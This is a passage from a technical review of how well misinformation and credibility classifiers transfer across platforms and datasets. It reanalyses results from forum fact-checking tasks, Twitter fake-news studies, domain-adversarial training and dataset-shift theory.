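Mihaylova and colleagues tested feature-set transfer by computing the 31 features on forum answers and training a new classifier to predict which answers were true. They kept only questions with a factual answer, such as a phone number or a visa rule, and only answers that earlier annotators had rated as good responses. Four annotators checked each answer against trusted sources, then discussed every case until they agreed. In a pilot, Mechanical Turk workers had been unreliable at this checking.

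The result was 249 answers to 71 questions. Of these, 128 were true and formed the positive class. The negative class of 121 is more mixed than its name suggests:

| Label | Answers |
|---|---|
| False | 22 |
| Partially true | 38 |
| True only under conditions the answer leaves out | 16 |
| The person answering was unsure | 26 |
| Not a factual statement | 19 |

Fewer than a fifth of the negative answers are plainly false, so the classifier mostly had to separate fully true answers from incomplete, hesitant or irrelevant ones. An answer like "That's what I heard" counts as negative because of how it is worded, whether or not the writer was right. Such answers should be easier to detect from style than confident mistakes are.

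The classifier was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two classes. The researchers tested it by holding out one question with all its answers, training on the other 70, and repeating this for each question. This kept answers to the same question, which often repeat one another, from appearing in both the training and test data.

| Features | Answers classified correctly | Accuracy |
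|---|---|---|
| None (always answering "true") | 128 | 51.4% |
| The 31 surface features | 140 | 56.2% |
| High-quality posts by 38 trusted users | 150 | 60.2% |
| Linguistic bias cues | 151 | 60.6% |
| Web search | 158 | 63.5% |
| Search of the whole forum | 163 | 65.5% |
| Combined system | 180 | 72.3% |

The surface features classified 12 more of the 249 answers correctly than the baseline did, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the surface features' accuracy of 56.2%, this is √(0.562 × 0.438 / 249), or about 3.1 points, so the gain is about one and a half standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 50% to 62%, which is too narrow because the formula treats the answers as independent when there are three or four to a question.

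The classifier correctly labelled 54 negative answers that a rule of always answering "true" would get wrong, but it mislabelled 42 true answers that the rule would get right. This result fits a small real effect about as well as no effect. The classifier was also barely better than chronological order at ranking answers. Its mean average precision (MAP), which rises as true answers move towards the top of each thread, was 64.9 out of 100, compared with 63.8 for chronological order.

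The linguistic bias cues come from published word lists of hedges, negations, subjective words and verbs such as "think" and "confirm". A classifier using these cues labeled 11 more answers correctly than one using the surface features, but the difference could also be due to chance. Strongly subjective words were the most useful cue. Verbs like "think" and "believe" ranked fifth, so the cues may have worked partly because the writers of 26 answers said they were unsure.

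The evidence from elsewhere in the forum is stronger. The program built a query from the question and the answer, searched all of Qatar Living and measured how similar the results were to the answer. It labelled 35 more answers correctly than the baseline did, far too many to be due to chance. Atanasova and colleagues describe an answer saying that smoking after dark is allowed during Ramadan. The program labelled it correctly only when it could use a retrieved post advising people not to smoke between sunrise and sunset. The program can compute similarity scores without understanding that post, but the scores measure something about the claim as well as how its author writes.

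The combined system's 72.3% may be a little high, because Mihaylova and colleagues optimised the combination for accuracy and do not mention using separate data to do so.

### Two explanations for the weak result

Mihaylova and colleagues give two reasons for the "modest performance" of the surface features. First, researchers designed the features to predict credibility, which is subjective, whereas the forum labels record veracity. Second, the features are too weak by themselves; on Twitter, they worked alongside features of the author, the topic and the spread of a message.

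If the first reason were the main one, the features should predict belief clearly better than truth on their original platform. They don't seem to, since the 62% accuracy in predicting readers' judgements in 2013 and the 64% that Vosoughi and colleagues got for the truth of rumours are about equally far above their baselines. A proper test would be to have readers rate the 249 forum answers and train the same classifier on their ratings.

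The second reason has some support on Twitter, where Vosoughi and colleagues got better results when they combined language features with features of the author and the spread. But author features did not help on the forum. Classifiers that used only a person's activity, or only the categories they posted in, were right about 106 of 249 answers (42.6%), fewer than the constant rule got right.

The two classifiers have identical scores, and each labelled 225 answers "true". Of the 24 that each labelled "not true", 23 were true. A classifier that had learned nothing from the features and gave the more common training label would produce this pattern. True answers outnumber the others by only seven, so holding out a thread with many true answers can make "not true" the more common label among the rest, and the classifier then gets nearly the whole thread wrong. The author features were therefore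 probably uninformative rather than misleading. A third group of author features, based on the quality of a person's earlier posts, scored 28.9%, which is too low to be chance and which nobody has explained.

In a later experiment, Atanasova and colleagues also combined the surface features with others. They built a new system for the same 249 answers and removed groups of features to see which mattered. The full system was 68.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 54.2% when they removed the evidence from the forum and the features describing how sentences relate to one another, leaving only the surface features, the bias cues and the results of web searches. With only the two removed groups, the system was 63.5% accurate.

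This counts against the idea that the surface features only needed to be combined with other features, but does not refute it. Qatar Living has no followers or reposts in the Twitter sense, so nobody has tested the original combination there. The change of unit from a whole topic to a single short answer may matter more than either explanation.

### Ranking forum answers with a classifier trained on tweets

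Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had entered SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, with a system described in *SUper Team at SemEval-2016 Task 3* (Mihaylova, Gencheva and colleagues, 2016). They trained a linear support vector machine on tweets from the 2013 study, using length, punctuation, emoticons, pronouns, user mentions and links, and then ran it on each answer in the Qatar Living forum. They fed the resulting label and probability, along with the features themselves, into a larger system for ranking answers.

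The target was answer quality. Annotators had marked each comment as good, potentially useful or bad according to how well it addressed the question, so a relevant but false answer counted as good.

The system won one of the three subtasks and did well in the others, but it is hard to say how much the Twitter classifier contributed. A feature-selection tool rated the classifier's credibility score highly, along with readability measures and the numbers of adjectives and nouns. The tool rates features one at a time, so the score may have duplicated something simpler, such as length. The team tested the system with many groups of features removed, but did not publish a result with only the credibility features removed, or a figure for how well the Twitter classifier worked by itself.

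As expected, good answers in the training data were more likely to contain links, but fewer than 10% of comments had one, which was too few to affect the ranking much. When the team removed the link features, mean average precision (MAP) on the test data for ranking comments within a thread went from 77.83 to 77.84. Removing the word2vec features instead lowered it to 74.61.

### The larger forum competition

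SemEval again used answers from Qatar Living in 2019, this time for a fact-checking task. *SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019) describes the data and the 11 entries, which labelled answers as true, false or non-factual. The organisers provided 495 answers for training, 112 for development and 310 for testing. As in the earlier dataset, they counted partially true, conditional and unsure answers as false. They classed answers that did not address the question as non-factual.

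The organisers report a majority baseline of 83.0% and conclude that no entry beat it. The two best entries were 81.5% and 79.1% accurate. However, 231 of the 310 answers in the published test set are non-factual, which would put the baseline at 74.5%, below both entries. The baseline's reported F1 score of 0.285, averaged over the three classes, also fits 74.5% and not 83%. But an accuracy of 81.5% is impossible on 310 answers, since 252 correct would give 81.3% and 253 would give 81.6%. The scored answers may therefore differ from those in the published count, so it is unclear which entries, if any, beat the baseline.

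Accuracy was a poor measure of fact-checking here because most of the test answers were not factual, so an entry could do well by recognising comments that did not answer the question. The winner's mean average precision (MAP) for ranking true answers first was 0.155, no better than the baseline's 0.156. The entry with the highest MAP, 0.571, had an accuracy of 52.7%.

The most accurate entry used BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text, along with the question's category and subject and the name of the person replying. The team also translated answers into Chinese and back to create reworded copies as extra training data. The runner-up further trained another pre-trained model on text from the forum and measured how similar each answer was to the others in its thread. Many entries included hand-built features of language and style, but the organisers single out external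 resources and pre-processing as crucial.

During pre-processing, teams commonly removed or replaced links and punctuation and corrected spelling, which erases much of what the 2011 features count. Some teams also removed or replaced numbers, which would make "6 months maximum" and "9 months maximum" identical. One team reported up to 5% better accuracy from cleaning the unlabelled forum text before training on it. The teams evidently considered links and misspellings mostly noise, but removing them could still discard useful evidence.

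### Crowd labels, journalists' labels and fake news

In *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, Buntain and Golbeck (2017) tested whether a classifier detects fake news better when trained on what people believe or on what is true. They trained one classifier on CREDBANK, which crowd workers labeled, and another on PHEME, which journalists labeled. The test stories came from partisan Facebook pages, and journalists at BuzzFeed News had fact-checked them.

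The Facebook data was not public, so the researchers searched Twitter for the headlines and computed the features from the tweets and replies they found. The experiment therefore tests the features on new stories and a different kind of news, but still on Twitter posts. It used 45 features covering the text, the authors, the structure of the conversation and changes over time. Of these, 14 came from the best 16 in the 2013 study.

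CREDBANK's raters considered nearly everything accurate, and the average event scored 1.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Buntain and Golbeck therefore called an event accurate if it averaged more than 1.9 and inaccurate if it averaged less than 1.467, and dropped the rest. So most of the "inaccurate" events were ones that raters found slightly less convincing than usual.

In CREDBANK, multiple exclamation marks, question marks and message length helped predict the crowd's ratings, while in PHEME, first- and third-person pronouns and replies that disagreed helped predict the journalists' findings. Only smiling emoticons, hashtags and the use of images or video were among the best features for both. Each set of features worked moderately well within its own dataset, with an AUC of 0.72 for CREDBANK and 0.74 for PHEME.

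The researchers then applied the classifiers to 35 BuzzFeed stories, 15 mostly true and 20 mostly false, and averaged the results over 20 rounds of training.

| Training labels | Accuracy | AUC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (CREDBANK) | 65.3% | 0.738 | 0.09 |
| Both datasets pooled | 51.0% | 0.531 | 0.59 |
| Journalists (PHEME) | 34.1% | 0.365 | 0.15 |

No classifier's predictions were significantly related to whether the stories were true. Buntain and Golbeck compare the results with a coin toss, but always answering "false" would be right for 20 of the stories (57.1%). The crowd-trained classifier got about 23 right. The journalist-trained classifier got about 12 right, so reversing its answers would have matched the crowd-trained classifier's score.

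The gap between the two classifiers, about 11 stories out of 35, is harder to attribute to chance. Buntain and Golbeck suggest that people share a story differently depending on whether it seems accurate to them, and that crowd ratings capture this better than the findings of journalists, who had outside information. If so, a classifier trained on what people believe would predict a story's accuracy better than one trained on whether stories are true.

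The result has other possible explanations. PHEME consists of breaking news, where someone who disagrees in a reply may be at the scene, while people replying to a partisan headline may disagree for political reasons. The two collections also differ in how their creators found the tweets, and the researchers had to rebuild the CREDBANK conversations to resemble those in PHEME. They name these structural differences as the main limitation and propose having both crowd workers and journalists label the same stories. Without such labels, the experiment mainly shows that a classifier can have an AUC of 0.74 in one collection and do worse than chance in another.

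### More recent work on other platforms

Faustini and Covões observe in *Fake news detection in multiple platforms and languages* that most studies either cover one language, usually English, or rely on features of particular platforms, such as Twitter or the Chinese site Sina Weibo. *Language-Independent Fake News Detection* looked for measures of complexity and style that work in American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish. They helped separate fake, legitimate and satirical news in these languages, but the study tested them on news articles, which give a program much more text to measure than a post does.

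Some researchers have rebuilt a feature set for a new platform. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (2023) uses 181 features of a story's content, source and spread. Many are standard in fake-news detection, but the researchers added others for images, publishers and how a story moves within and outside WhatsApp. A better result with such a set would be weak evidence that the older features transfer, because the new ones might explain it.

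*Identifying and Characterizing Active Citizens who Refute Misinformation in Social Media* (2022) compares Twitter with Weibo, but it classifies users rather than posts. Its neural network uses a person's posts to distinguish users who post misinformation from those who refute it, with F1 scores of 80.2 on Twitter and 85.1 on Weibo. The researchers leave cross-lingual tests to future work, so these scores don't show whether a model trained on one platform works on the other.

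*MPPFND* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of a single cue, the sentiment of comments on a story. It follows news items that spread on several platforms at once, so the claims stay the same while the audience changes. Comment sentiment distinguished true from fake news on X and Reddit, but was only moderately effective on YouTube. The researchers therefore built a detector that learns separately how news spreads on each platform, and found that using the differences between platforms improved detection.

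## Tests of text classifiers across datasets and platforms

Neural text classifiers learn their own cues from the words of labelled posts, rather than counting features that a researcher has listed. Many score above 90% on posts from the same collection as their training data, but they do much worse on other collections.

### How a network finds its own cues

A neural text classifier converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and combines these lists into one for the whole post. A final layer, which works much like logistic regression, computes a score from the combined list. Training adjusts both the final layer's weights and the way the network turns words into numbers, so researchers don't choose in advance which features it measures. Most classifiers start from a pre-trained language model such as BERT, which researchers fine-tune by continuing its training on labelled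 posts.

Text classifiers look attractive for work on several platforms. In *Using Deep Networks and Transfer Learning to Address Disinformation*, Dhamani, Azunre and colleagues (2019) pointed out that every platform has text, whereas the same account and network data may not be available everywhere. They proposed a neural network that reads single characters and therefore needs no reference vocabulary. Such a network can use the letters that "colapsed" shares with "collapsed", even though the misspelling would be missing from a word list. But they tested the network on spam emails, film reviews and political posts, and did not try a misinformation classifier on a second platform.

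A neural network will learn anything that separates the labels in its training data, including the topic, source or date. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, found an extreme case in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two standard collections of tweets labelled true, false, unverified or non-rumour. They trained a classifier on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number, which reveal roughly when the user posted it. On Twitter15, the classifier had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 80, compared with 91 for the best published system and about 25 for random guessing.

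The words also indicate the date. No true tweet in either collection contains "Clinton" or "Trump". In Twitter16, "steve" is a strong sign of falsehood because the collection has 12 exact copies and five near copies of one false tweet about Steve Jobs. A network trained to treat "steve" as a sign of falsehood will do well on test tweets from this collection, but badly on posts about other people named Steve.

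### New events and new datasets

Pelrine and colleagues also fine-tuned nine language models on the PHEME collection of tweets about breaking news. In one test they split the tweets about five events at random, so that tweets about each event appeared in both the training and test data. In another they trained on four events and tested on the fifth, the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Both tests used the labels true, false and unverified, so the main difference was whether the models had been trained on tweets about the events they were tested on.

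| Model | Parameters | Macro F1, random division | Macro F1, unseen event |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 87.7 | 29.0 |
| CT-BERT | 340 million | 84.6 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 110 million | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4 million | 67.3 | 36.5 |

Random guessing among three equally common classes would score about 33, so none of these models did noticeably better than guessing on the unseen event. The smallest model scored highest, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise the other four events. With one test event and one training run per model, the ranking could also be due to chance.

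An older system scored 51.3 on the same test. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that it avoided the failure by using information beyond the content of the tweets, but elsewhere they describe it as taking text as input. Its training also covered related tasks, such as recognising whether a tweet supports or denies a rumour, and this may instead explain its better score.

Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, fine-tuned BERT-based models on five rumour datasets and tested each model on all five. The models did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on, and small rule-based changes to a rumour's wording could change their predictions. Differences in what the labels mean may explain part of the poor performance across datasets. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, point out that the PHEME labels in the 2021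 study separate rumours from non-rumours, while the Twitter15 and Twitter16 labels separate true claims from false ones.

Kochkina and colleagues tested five neural models that read a rumour together with the replies to it, using PHEME, Twitter15, Twitter16 and a new set of Twitter conversations about COVID-19. They kept the meaning of the labels consistent, but all five models still did much worse on a dataset they had not trained on. The drop was larger when the vocabularies of the training and test datasets differed more, even though reading the replies might have helped the models cope with unfamiliar words. Researchers had built such models on the assumption that people react to rumours in similar ways whatever the topic.

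It is hard to say whether the unfamiliar words caused the drop. Later rumours always concern new topics, as Kochkina and colleagues acknowledge, so the words, subject and date all change together. All four datasets came from Twitter, so a classifier can fail badly even on new data from the same platform.

*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) found the same problem in research on lying. It combined 14 English datasets with a total of 164,085 truthful and deceptive texts, including product reviews, court testimony and messages from strategy games. Models trained on one dataset transferred poorly to the others, especially when the kind of text differed.

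The datasets all label some texts "deceptive" but otherwise have little in common. The average text has nine tokens in one dataset and nearly 4,700 in another, and the share of deceptive texts ranges from 5% to 80%. In the data from the game Mafia, each text contains everything a player wrote in one game, and the label is the player's randomly assigned role, so a "deceptive" text probably includes many true statements. For another dataset, researchers took truthful reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and hired Mechanical Turk workers to write the deceptive ones. A classifier could do well on this dataset by distinguishing customers from hired writers, without detecting deception itself.

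### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training penalises a network for learning cues that are peculiar to one platform. It uses labelled posts from a source platform and unlabelled posts from a target platform. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Joshi, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) applied this method to posts about COVID-19.

Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns a post into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses the list to decide whether the post is true or false, and a domain classifier uses the same list to guess whether the post came from the source or the target. Each round of training has four steps:

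1. The feature extractor processes a batch of posts from both platforms.
2. The label predictor classifies the source posts, which gives an error L_y. It can't learn from the target posts, because they have no labels.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of all the posts, which gives an error L_d.
4. The computer adjusts the label predictor to reduce L_y and the domain classifier to reduce L_d, but it adjusts the feature extractor to reduce L_y and *increase* L_d.

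The extractor therefore gets better at separating true posts from false ones while it hides where they came from. For each of its parameters θ, the update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

Here μ is the step size, λ sets how much weight the disguise gets, and the two derivatives give the rate at which each error grows as θ increases. Suppose that the rates are 0.2 for L_y and 0.5 for L_d, and that μ = 0.1. Ordinary training would change θ by −0.02. With λ = 1, the change is −0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = +0.03, so the network accepts a slightly larger labelling error to make the platforms harder to tell apart. With λ = 0.1 the change is −0.015, and the label still decides the direction. (In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier produces the minus sign.)

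The method can discard cues that reveal the platform. It can't detect when a remaining cue is associated with true posts on one platform and false posts on the other, because that would require labels from both. It also leads to errors when the share of true posts differs between platforms, because a network that makes the two collections look alike will tend to label a similar share of each as true. In the vaccine data that Joshi and colleagues collected, 45% of the labelled news items and 85% of the labelled Reddit posts were true.

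### Results on Twitter, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube

Joshi and colleagues first trained on news items alone, then on news and Instagram posts together. The table gives the accuracy on each test platform, with the AUC in brackets. "Ordinary" means without the domain classifier.

| Test platform | True and false posts collected | News, ordinary | News, adversarial | News and Instagram, ordinary | News and Instagram, adversarial |
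|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 182 and 346 | 62.2% (0.74) | 76.1% (0.85) | 69.5% (0.61) | 65.6% (0.72) |
| Instagram | 30 and 59 | 69.5% (0.61) | 62.5% (0.70) | – | – |
| Reddit | 39 and 7 | 60.3% (0.52) | 60.3% (0.56) | 60.3% (0.52) | 50.0% (0.48) |
| YouTube | 4 and 10 | 62.5% (0.63) | 62.5% (0.63) | 62.5% (0.63) | 90.0% (0.80) |
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 225 and 363 | – | – | 88.5% (0.97) | 67.3% (0.69) |

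When the training data was news, the method helped on Twitter, made no difference on YouTube and hardly any on Reddit, and lowered accuracy but raised AUC on Instagram. When Instagram was added to the training data, accuracy rose on YouTube but fell on Twitter, on Reddit and on the three platforms combined.

The results of the second experiment are too unreliable to interpret. The "ordinary" figures for Reddit and YouTube are identical to those from training on news alone, and the one for Twitter is identical to the earlier figure for Instagram, so they probably do not come from a network that had also trained on Instagram. The combined accuracy of 88.5% is also impossible if the test posts are the same, because it should fall within the range for the three platforms, which is 60.3% to 69.5%.

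The large gain on YouTube came from a dataset that began with 14 labelled comments. Joshi and colleagues enlarged their data by replacing words and by translating posts into other languages and back, so the test may have contained several versions of the same few comments. On Twitter, labelling every post "false" would have been correct for 65.5% of the posts originally collected, though the added versions will have changed this baseline.

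The adversarial method gave a clearer improvement on CoAID, a larger public collection of COVID-19 news and related tweets. For a network trained on the news articles and tested on tweets, it raised F1 from 0.65 to 0.81, mostly by raising recall from 0.52 to 0.73. F1 on the news articles fell from 0.83 to 0.78. This kind of transfer may be easy, because many of the claims in the tweets may also have been in the training articles. Pelrine and colleagues noticed that many CoAID tweets about the same news item have similar or identical text, and tweets that share an article often repeat its headline.

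Joshi and colleagues removed links, hashtags, user mentions, punctuation and common pronouns from the posts before training the network, so any transfer did not depend on the cues in the 2011 list.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer language models have learned from far more text than these networks, but they still transfer unevenly. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one misinformation dataset at a time and found that it generalised poorly to the others. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the labels in a dataset but have no causal connection with truth.

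To remove the shortcuts, the study built two new datasets in which the same kinds of rules generate both the true and the false items, so writing style should do very little to distinguish them. On datasets that require factual knowledge, detectors performed up to 39.8% worse than on AntiVax, a standard collection. This suggests that much of their success on ordinary datasets did not depend on factual knowledge.

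Large language models contain a lot of factual knowledge, and *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) tried to read it from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. The method finds a direction in these activations that separates false claims from true ones, then checks where a new claim lies along it. This direction might transfer between datasets better than style does, since it could reflect what the model has learned about the world.

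The direction transferred fairly well between two of the three datasets, FACTORS and LIAR, with accuracy falling by 5–10%. A direction from AVeriTeC lost up to 20% on FACTORS in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, but on LIAR its accuracy stayed almost the same or improved modestly. Larger models tended to lose less. According to the researchers, FACTORS and LIAR transferred better because they consist of bare statements with a balanced mix of labels, whereas AVeriTeC depends more on evidence.

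These drops are relative, so their importance depends on the starting accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy on its own dataset would have 48% after losing a fifth of it, which is below chance if half the claims are true. The experiment also tests transfer between collections of claims, which are clearer than social media posts, where someone may only partly state a claim while joking with a friend.

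*E-CaTCH* (2025) reports a much better result. Its detector groups posts by event and combines text, images and changes over time. After training on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, it reached 88.2% and 87.8% accuracy on two other datasets. When trained on those datasets and tested on Fakeddit, it reached 89.5% and 89.1%. Neither test involved further training on the new data. The datasets differ in platform, linguistic style and class balance, so this is the strongest evidence here that a learned detector can transfer. It is weaker evidence that text features transfer, because the images or the grouping by event may explain the result. The accuracies also need to be compared with the majority baseline of each test set.

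*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) estimates how much misinformation circulates and gives separate results for each platform and language, partly because sites restrict access to their data in different ways. It notes that the same claim can vary in length, format and detail across platforms, and concludes from earlier research that detectors often do not transfer easily between platforms.

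### Keeping only the portable cues

Another approach is to exclude topic from the classifier's inputs. Castelo, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages*, used only linguistic style and web markup, the code that lays out a page. They report that accuracy stayed high as the topics in the news changed. The markup features are of little use for classifying posts, because a platform displays true and false posts with the same layout.

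*Learning to Detect Few-Shot-Few-Clue Misinformation* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two related attempts by other researchers. One concentrates on syntax and function words, which people need for any subject. The other is an adversarial network like the one above, except that its extra classifier predicts the event instead of the platform. Zhang and colleagues looked for shared starting parameters that a model could adapt to a new topic from a few labelled examples.

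Style features that work on one source do not always work on another. *In Search of Credible News* (2019) tested classifiers on three sets of Bulgarian news. Style features worked relatively well on two sets but did not help on the third, from the broadcaster bTV. Features based on word meaning did even better than style features on the first set, but much less well on the other two. On the first set, adding all the other features to them raised accuracy only marginally, to 99.36%. The credible articles in that set came from the same source as those in the training data, so the near-perfect score may partly reflect recognition of the newspaper.

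Merenda and Gómez Pérez (2023), in *Capturing Pertinent Symbolic Features for Enhanced Content-Based Misinformation Detection*, combined a language model with counts of style, readability, sentiment and emotion. They gave it 50 labelled examples of each new task. The average macro F1 over five tasks was 73.3 with the extra features and 67.1 without them.

| New task | Without extra features | With extra features |
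|---|---|---|
| Propaganda articles | 63.5 | 68.6 |
| Fake news articles | 78.4 | 74.9 |
| Fake news headlines | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| COVID-19 tweets worth checking | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| COVID-19 tweets with a false claim | 45.9 | 71.5 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the last task. On the other four, the extra features raise the average from 72.4 to 73.8. The last dataset has 260 tweets, 37 of which contain a false claim, and a rule that never flags a tweet would score about 46. The plain model had apparently learned nothing from its 50 examples, so the improvement depends on how the two models classified about 30 tweets with false claims.

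The features that predicted the label also changed from one dataset to the next. Colons and exclamation marks per sentence were among the best predictors of fake headlines, while length and emoticons were among the best predictors of false claims about COVID-19. Merenda and Gómez Pérez selected the features separately for each task and retrained the model on it, so this is feature-set transfer. Their results are some evidence that counting stylistic features is still useful alongside a language model when labels are scarce, but they do not identify a set of cues that works everywhere.

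### Two other prediction tasks

Text classifiers can transfer well when the thing they predict looks similar on every platform. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors trained to distinguish human posts from versions reworded by seven language models, using posts from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. In English and Spanish, detectors trained on Telegram had an average AUC of 0.96 on Telegram and between 0.92 and 0.98 on the other four platforms. Detectors trained on Discord transferred less well, with AUC falling from 0.98 on Discord to 0.82 on Twitter. Macko and colleagues suggest that Telegram works well for training because its texts vary more in length and form.

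The same language models generated the machine texts for all five platforms, so the same patterns of wording recur across them. False posts, such as a wrong visa rule on a Qatari forum and an invented explosion at the White House, have no common source of this kind. When Macko and colleagues changed both the kind of text and the language model that generated it, detectors that need no training could outperform the trained ones.

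Mental-health classifiers transferred poorly in an audit by Pall and Yadav (2026), *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. The models sorted posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal, and their AUC was 0.983 to 0.987 on posts from the training collection. On Twitter, AUC fell to between 0.596 and 0.611. On Reddit, three models scored between 0.637 and 0.685. This range excludes a fourth model, which had already trained on the collection used for the Reddit test. The model that scored 0.685 had also trained on data that partly overlapped with that collection, so its score may be too high. For most combinations of model and category, the ten most influential words in the training collection and the ten most influential on Twitter shared no words.

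The labels and the length of the posts changed along with the platform. The test posts were labeled for emotion, and the researchers converted these labels to stress labels, for example by counting anger as stress. The training posts averaged 118 words, while the test posts averaged 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. Pall and Yadav argue that the conversion did not cause the drop in performance, because three other ways of grouping the emotion categories gave similar drops. But all of these groupings start from the same emotion labels, and someone who writes an angry tweet is not necessarily under stress. Further training on 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised the AUC by an average of 0.216, but those examples trained the models on the new labels as well as the new platform.

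## Why the same cue can mean different things in two communities

Even within Twitter, the same cue can be associated with credibility in one study and doubt in another. In *Credibility in Context*, O’Donovan, Kang and colleagues (2012) found question marks, exclamation marks and smileys somewhat more often in tweets that readers judged credible. Castillo and colleagues had linked such punctuation with doubt in the 2011 study and again in 2013.

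O'Donovan and colleagues had 236 Mechanical Turk workers rate the credibility of tweets from 1 to 5. They collected 6,369 ratings, mostly of tweets about the 2011 conflict in Libya. They counted 1 and 2 as "not credible" and 4 and 5 as "credible", and dropped the 3s. Tweets averaged about 0.1 question marks and 0.15 exclamation marks, so the reversal depends on a minority of the tweets. The researchers report no significance test for it.

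The earlier studies judged whole topics, which may explain part of the reversal. A question mark in a single tweet may just belong to a headline. Sikdar and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later complained that credibility research has no accepted benchmark, which makes it hard to compare studies or generalise from them.

O'Donovan and colleagues also counted features in tweets on eight topics. Tweets about #Libya had the highest combined score for feature use, at 0.13, compared with 0.09 for #superbowl, 0.07 for #love and 0.06 for #facebook. (The paper prints the last three as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, but the decimal points must be misplaced, because it also puts Libya 44% above the Super Bowl.) Having more features to work with doesn't necessarily make automated prediction easier in a crisis, as the researchers suggest it might, because a feature only helps if its frequency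 differs between credible and doubtful tweets. In their data, the combined score was almost the same for credible tweets (0.145) as for the others (0.148).

O'Donovan and colleagues' best argument is a thought experiment about an earthquake in Turkey. Links might be useless as a signal, since few pages would exist to link to yet. Everyone might write emotionally, whether or not their information was right, and the people at the scene might be new users with few followers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a feature's usefulness can vary greatly with context, both in how often people use it and how they use it. In their conference slides, they describe an earlier experiment in which a classifier based on author features was about 88.5% accurate, but the results varied greatly between topics.

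### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the features of a post and y for its label, here true or false. P(x) describes how common the features are, P(y) gives the share of true posts, and P(y|x) is the probability that a post with features x is true. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, name a type of shift after each:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same.
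- In prior probability shift, P(y) changes, but true posts still look like the old true posts and false posts like the old false ones.
- In concept shift, the relationship between features and labels changes.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that on platform A, half of all posts are true, and links appear in 60% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a post with a link is true is

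0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

On platform A, a link raises the probability that a post is true from 50% to 67%. On platform B, links appear in 20% of true posts and 40% of false ones, so a link lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. Platforms C and D have the same link rates as A but different shares of true posts.

| Platform | Share of true posts | Links in true posts | Links in false posts | Chance of truth with a link | Chance of truth without one |
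|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 40% | 33% | 57% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 30% | 95% | 84% |

A link is still evidence that a post is true on C and D, because links are still twice as common in true posts as in false ones. A new prior changes how likely a post is to be true, but it can't change whether a link raises or lowers that likelihood. A logistic regression with the link as its only feature would give it a weight of 1.25 on A, C and D, and −0.98 on B.

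The wrong prior can still make the classifications much less accurate. The rule that works best on A labels a post true if it has a link and false otherwise. It is 65% accurate on A and 61% accurate on D, where calling every post true would be 90% accurate.

This error is easy to correct if the new share of true posts is known, because only the constant b needs to change. The bridge post from the first section had a total score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. If its classifier was trained on an even split and 90% of posts on the new platform are true, the correction adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the score, which raises the probability to 0.85. Changing the constant doesn't work on B, where the rule from A is only 40% accurate, because the weight itself is wrong. That error can be detected only with labelled posts from B.

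Covariate shift does less harm in this example. If only 10% of posts had links, but posts with links were still true 67% of the time and posts without them 36% of the time, the rule would be 64% accurate. Covariate shift does more harm when the new posts have feature values that were rare in the classifier's training data.

The share of false posts varies a good deal in practice. For spring 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* puts misinformation at 20.1% on TikTok, 11.9% on Facebook, 8.7% on X and 1.3% on LinkedIn, among widely viewed posts that fact-checkers classed as misinformation, credible or unverifiable. It was 17.5% for posts in French and 5.0% for posts in Spanish. If true and false posts included links at the same rates as on platform A, and all posts other than misinformation counted as true, a post without a link would be false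 31% of the time on TikTok and 2% of the time on LinkedIn.

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether the label records readers' judgements or the truth of a post. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish problems in which the features cause the label from those in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Readers' judgements are closer to the first kind, because a reader sees a feature such as a link and then decides whether to believe the post. Truth is closer to the second, because a reported event, such as a bridge collapse, either happened or did not before anybody wrote about it. A change of platform can alter the mix of posts and the meaning of a cue at the same time, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call such combined shifts currently impossible to solve.

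### What the theory promises

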